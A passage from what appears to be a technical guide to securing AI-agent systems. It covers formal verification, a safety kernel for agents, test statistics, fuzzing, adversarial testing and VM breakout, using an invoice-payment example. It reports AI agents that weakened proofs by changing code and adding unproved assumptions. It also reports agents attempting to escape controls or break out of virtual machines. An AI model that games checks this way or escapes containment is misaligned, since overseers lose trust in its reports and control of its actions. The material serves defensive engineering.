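None of these proofs shows whether the scopes are right. Suppose a builder runs the five components on seL4 and, to make debugging easier, gives Reader a capability to write to Payer's memory. A forged email misleads Reader, which rewrites the payment that Payer is about to request. Every theorem still holds, including the integrity proof, which guarantees only that Reader can change nothing beyond what its capabilities allow. The capability added for debugging allows Reader to rewrite the payment.

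seL4 comes with a tool that reads a description of who should hold which capabilities and, in some configurations, provably sets up the system to match. This prevents mistakes in carrying out the description, but the description would still contain Reader's extra capability. Somebody has to compare it with the work each component does.

### Cheaper proofs

Few companies could spend 20 person-years on a proof. Language models are reducing this labor by writing proofs for a program to check, as one did for Tether. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a fairly small model (7 billion parameters) proved 51.67% of 660 theorems taken from the seL4 project. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving all of seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals with existing proof-writing agents would cost $0.9–1.8 million in model fees. That estimate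 multiplies the number of goals by one agent's average cost per benchmark problem ($12.60), so the actual cost could be quite different.

The most impressive result so far is a complete proof of xv6, a small Unix-like operating-system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify it in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. The work took 102 days, including building the framework, and produced 1.6 million lines of proof. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs, and one in the official model of the processor. The proof covers the compiled program, including the assembly and start-up code that seL4's proofs assume correct. After each change to xv6, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

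The comparison with seL4 needs some care. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that user programs can't corrupt xv6, but they didn't prove that programs can't learn each other's secrets or that the system will ever produce any output. They also guided the agents closely, with prompts totaling about three times the length of their already long paper.

The agents sometimes made a proof easier by weakening what it was supposed to show. One agent failed to notice a bug, then changed the xv6 code and added an unproved assumption to get past it. Another time, the agents proved that files survive a power failure, but the theorem assumed that the machine starts with a fresh disk after every reboot, so it did not cover the files that were on the disk when the power failed. The proof was valid for the theorem as stated, so the checker correctly accepted it. The agents had noted the problem in a long project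 document, which the researchers had not read in full.

People therefore have to read the theorem and its assumptions, but not the proof. For the invoice system, this is a reason to prove a few short statements, such as the daily limit, about the code that decides on payments, and to write them in words that the finance staff can check.

### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel, of the company ARYA Labs, proved one small part of their software and tested the rest. They require four properties of a kernel for AI agents:

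1. **Process separation.** The kernel runs in its own process, and the agent can't write to its code, settings or stored data.
2. **Enforcement on the only path.** Every action with real consequences passes through the kernel first, and the agent has no other route.
3. **Refusal on failure.** An action fails if the kernel does, and the agent can't start at all without a working kernel.
4. **Signed evidence outside the kernel.** Outsiders can verify the log with a key that belongs to the operator. The kernel doesn't hold the private half, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can't forge a log that passes the check.

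A checking tool called Kani proved part of the third property. The software contains a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests to the kernel after repeated failures, waits, and then sends a single trial request. One short function decides whether a request may go out. Its inputs are the breaker's state (closed, open or half-open), whether the waiting time is over, and whether a trial request is already under way, giving 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible cases. Kani confirmed that the function refuses the request in all four cases where it should.

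This proof applies to the code that actually runs, which is a strength, but the result is small. Running all 12 cases as an ordinary test, which Dobrin and Chmiel include, gives the same assurance about the function. The function also has no effect on which actions the kernel permits. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that the code that applies the policy, signs approvals and maintains the log has tests but no proof.

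They then tested the kernel on a copy of ARYA's own product, an AI system that modifies itself. An adversary built to escape the system's controls made 1,000 attempts to change it. The kernel allowed 296 harmless changes and refused all 704 attempts on the protected core, which includes the policy and the kernel itself. With the emergency stop on, the kernel refused 300 further changes, including harmless ones. In a separate test of 6,240 authorisation requests, 3,015 of them forged, no attack got through.

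Dobrin and Chmiel tested their own system against attacks they chose. They state that the results cover only the kinds of attack they tried, and that they did not confirm what happened to the permitted changes afterwards. They also assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key. When Dobrin and Chmiel published, no outside team had tried to break the kernel.

### How much a count of zero failures proves

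Suppose each attack has the same unknown chance p of getting through, independently of the others. The probability that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound, and it works well once n is above about 30. For smaller n, solving the equation exactly is better.

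| Attacks, none successful | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 704 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 6,240 | 0.05% |

At a true rate of 0.3%, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would still have a 95% chance of at least one success.

When all n trials succeed instead, the standard Wilson interval gives a 95% lower bound of n/(n + 3.84) on the success rate. The 57% for five successes out of five in Li and colleagues' tests comes from this formula.

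Both bounds require independent trials, but tests of a kernel are rarely independent. A deterministic kernel gives the same answer to the same request in the same state, so repeating a refused request 1,000 times is little better than sending it once. For one group of tests, Dobrin and Chmiel list eight classes of attack. If each class counted as a single trial, the upper bound would be 31%.

The bounds also assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones, but an attacker can choose requests that don't. Suppose the company's kernel misreads amounts written in an unusual format that appears in one random request in a million. A test with 1,000 random requests would miss the bug 99.9% of the time. An attacker who finds the bug, perhaps by reading the source code, can use the format in every request, which raises the kernel's failure rate from one in a million to 100%. More random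 tests would hardly help, so the testers need to search for inputs that the kernel misreads, as an attacker would.

### Fuzzing, fault injection and adversarial testing

Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find cases its developers didn't think of. The testers need some way to recognise a wrong answer. Sistla and colleagues fuzzed Tether's translation of system calls into abstract actions, which their Lean proofs don't cover. They generated chains of file operations whose correct labels they knew, carried out each step by a randomly chosen Linux method, and compared Tether's decisions with the correct ones.

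For the invoice system, a second program could recompute the day's total from the full list of payments after every generated request. Any difference from the kernel's running total would reveal a bug. Comparing two versions of a kernel can reveal bugs in a similar way. When Dobrin and Chmiel rewrote their kernel in another programming language, both versions gave matching answers to 1,000 test requests. After the new version went into use, they began replaying a full set of 570 requests every day. The first replay found nine differences that a smaller sample, run after each code change, had missed.

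Fault injection means deliberately breaking parts of the system to see whether it fails safely. Dobrin and Chmiel made their kernel return errors, respond too slowly, become unreachable, and send replies with forged signatures. The calling program never treated any of these as approval. In the invoice system, testers could stop the kernel between each pair of steps in a payment, fill the disk that holds the log, and cut the connection to the bank halfway through a request. After each fault, they should compare the bank statement with the log.

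In adversarial testing, a person or an AI agent tries to break the system and changes tactics after each failure. Sistla and colleagues told an agent to get past Tether, either to send out a secret file or to alter a protected one. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts at first. They traced the successes to gaps in how Tether tracks files and fixed those gaps. By the third version, the success rate was 0%.

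The fixes are more valuable than the final count of zero successful attacks because each one removes a specific cause, whereas changing the instructions of a model-based monitor may leave similar attacks working. The test used only ten tasks, one attacking model (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and a simple artificial environment, and it excluded actions that Tether doesn't claim to handle. If each task counts as one trial, zero successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. A stronger model might also find gaps that this one missed.

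### When the layer underneath fails

Even a correct kernel can be compromised if an attacker gains control of the machine it runs on. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports that an AI agent broke out of an ordinary virtual machine three times in a 2026 test. Builders should therefore plan for an isolation layer to fail.

One precaution is to keep the trusted computing base small. Every device, service and library that a virtual machine shares with its host is another place for a flaw, so the builder should remove any that the component doesn't use.

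Fast patching matters more than it used to, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was and AI agents can shorten the time they need to exploit it. The company should set a deadline for installing security updates, such as two days, and suspend payments if it misses the deadline. The same applies to verified software, as the seL4 releases show.

The builder also needs layers that don't share a weakness. If an attacker gets past each of two layers 1% of the time, the chance of getting past both is 0.01% only if the failures are independent. Landlock and seccomp both depend on Linux, so a single flaw in Linux can defeat both. Dobrin and Chmiel place four checkpoints in front of an action, but if their kernel wrongly approved everything, all four would let the action through, and the signed log would reveal the fault only afterwards.

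In the invoice system, the trusted kernel could run on a separate small computer that accepts only requests in a fixed format. An attacker who broke out of Reader's virtual machine would then find no bank password on the host machine. The company could also ask its bank to enforce the £5,000 daily limit. The bank's check would hold even if the attacker controlled every computer the company owns, provided that changing the limit requires a step those computers can't perform, such as a phone call.

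### An acceptance checklist

Before the system handles real money, someone who didn't build it should ask for the evidence below. Staff should repeat the relevant tests after any change to the kernel, the components or the access matrix.

| Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| No component can get around the kernel | A list of every path to each resource, with the result of a scripted attempt on each path from each component's account |
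| Each scope fits its component's work | For every right in the access matrix, the task step that needs it, and a recorded refusal of a request just outside it |
| The invariants hold | A machine-checked proof, with the theorem and its assumptions in plain words and approved by the finance staff |
| The proof and tests apply to the running program | A matching hash of the tested program and the installed one, and a named person responsible for checking each assumption |
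| Budgets hold when requests overlap | A test with many simultaneous requests, in which spending plus reservations never exceeds the cap |
| The kernel fails safely | Fault-injection results for every step of a payment, checked against the bank statement |
| The log reveals tampering | Test copies with an edited entry and a missing end, both of which the accountant's stored hash exposes |
| Ordinary work gets through | A month of past invoices replayed through the kernel, with a reason for each refusal |
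| Determined attackers fail | A report by outside testers who had the source code, with a fix and a repeat test for everything they found |
| A breakout does limited damage | An exercise in which testers start with full control of Reader's machine and can't exceed Reader's scope |
| Updates arrive in time | Dates of the last ten security updates and of their installation |
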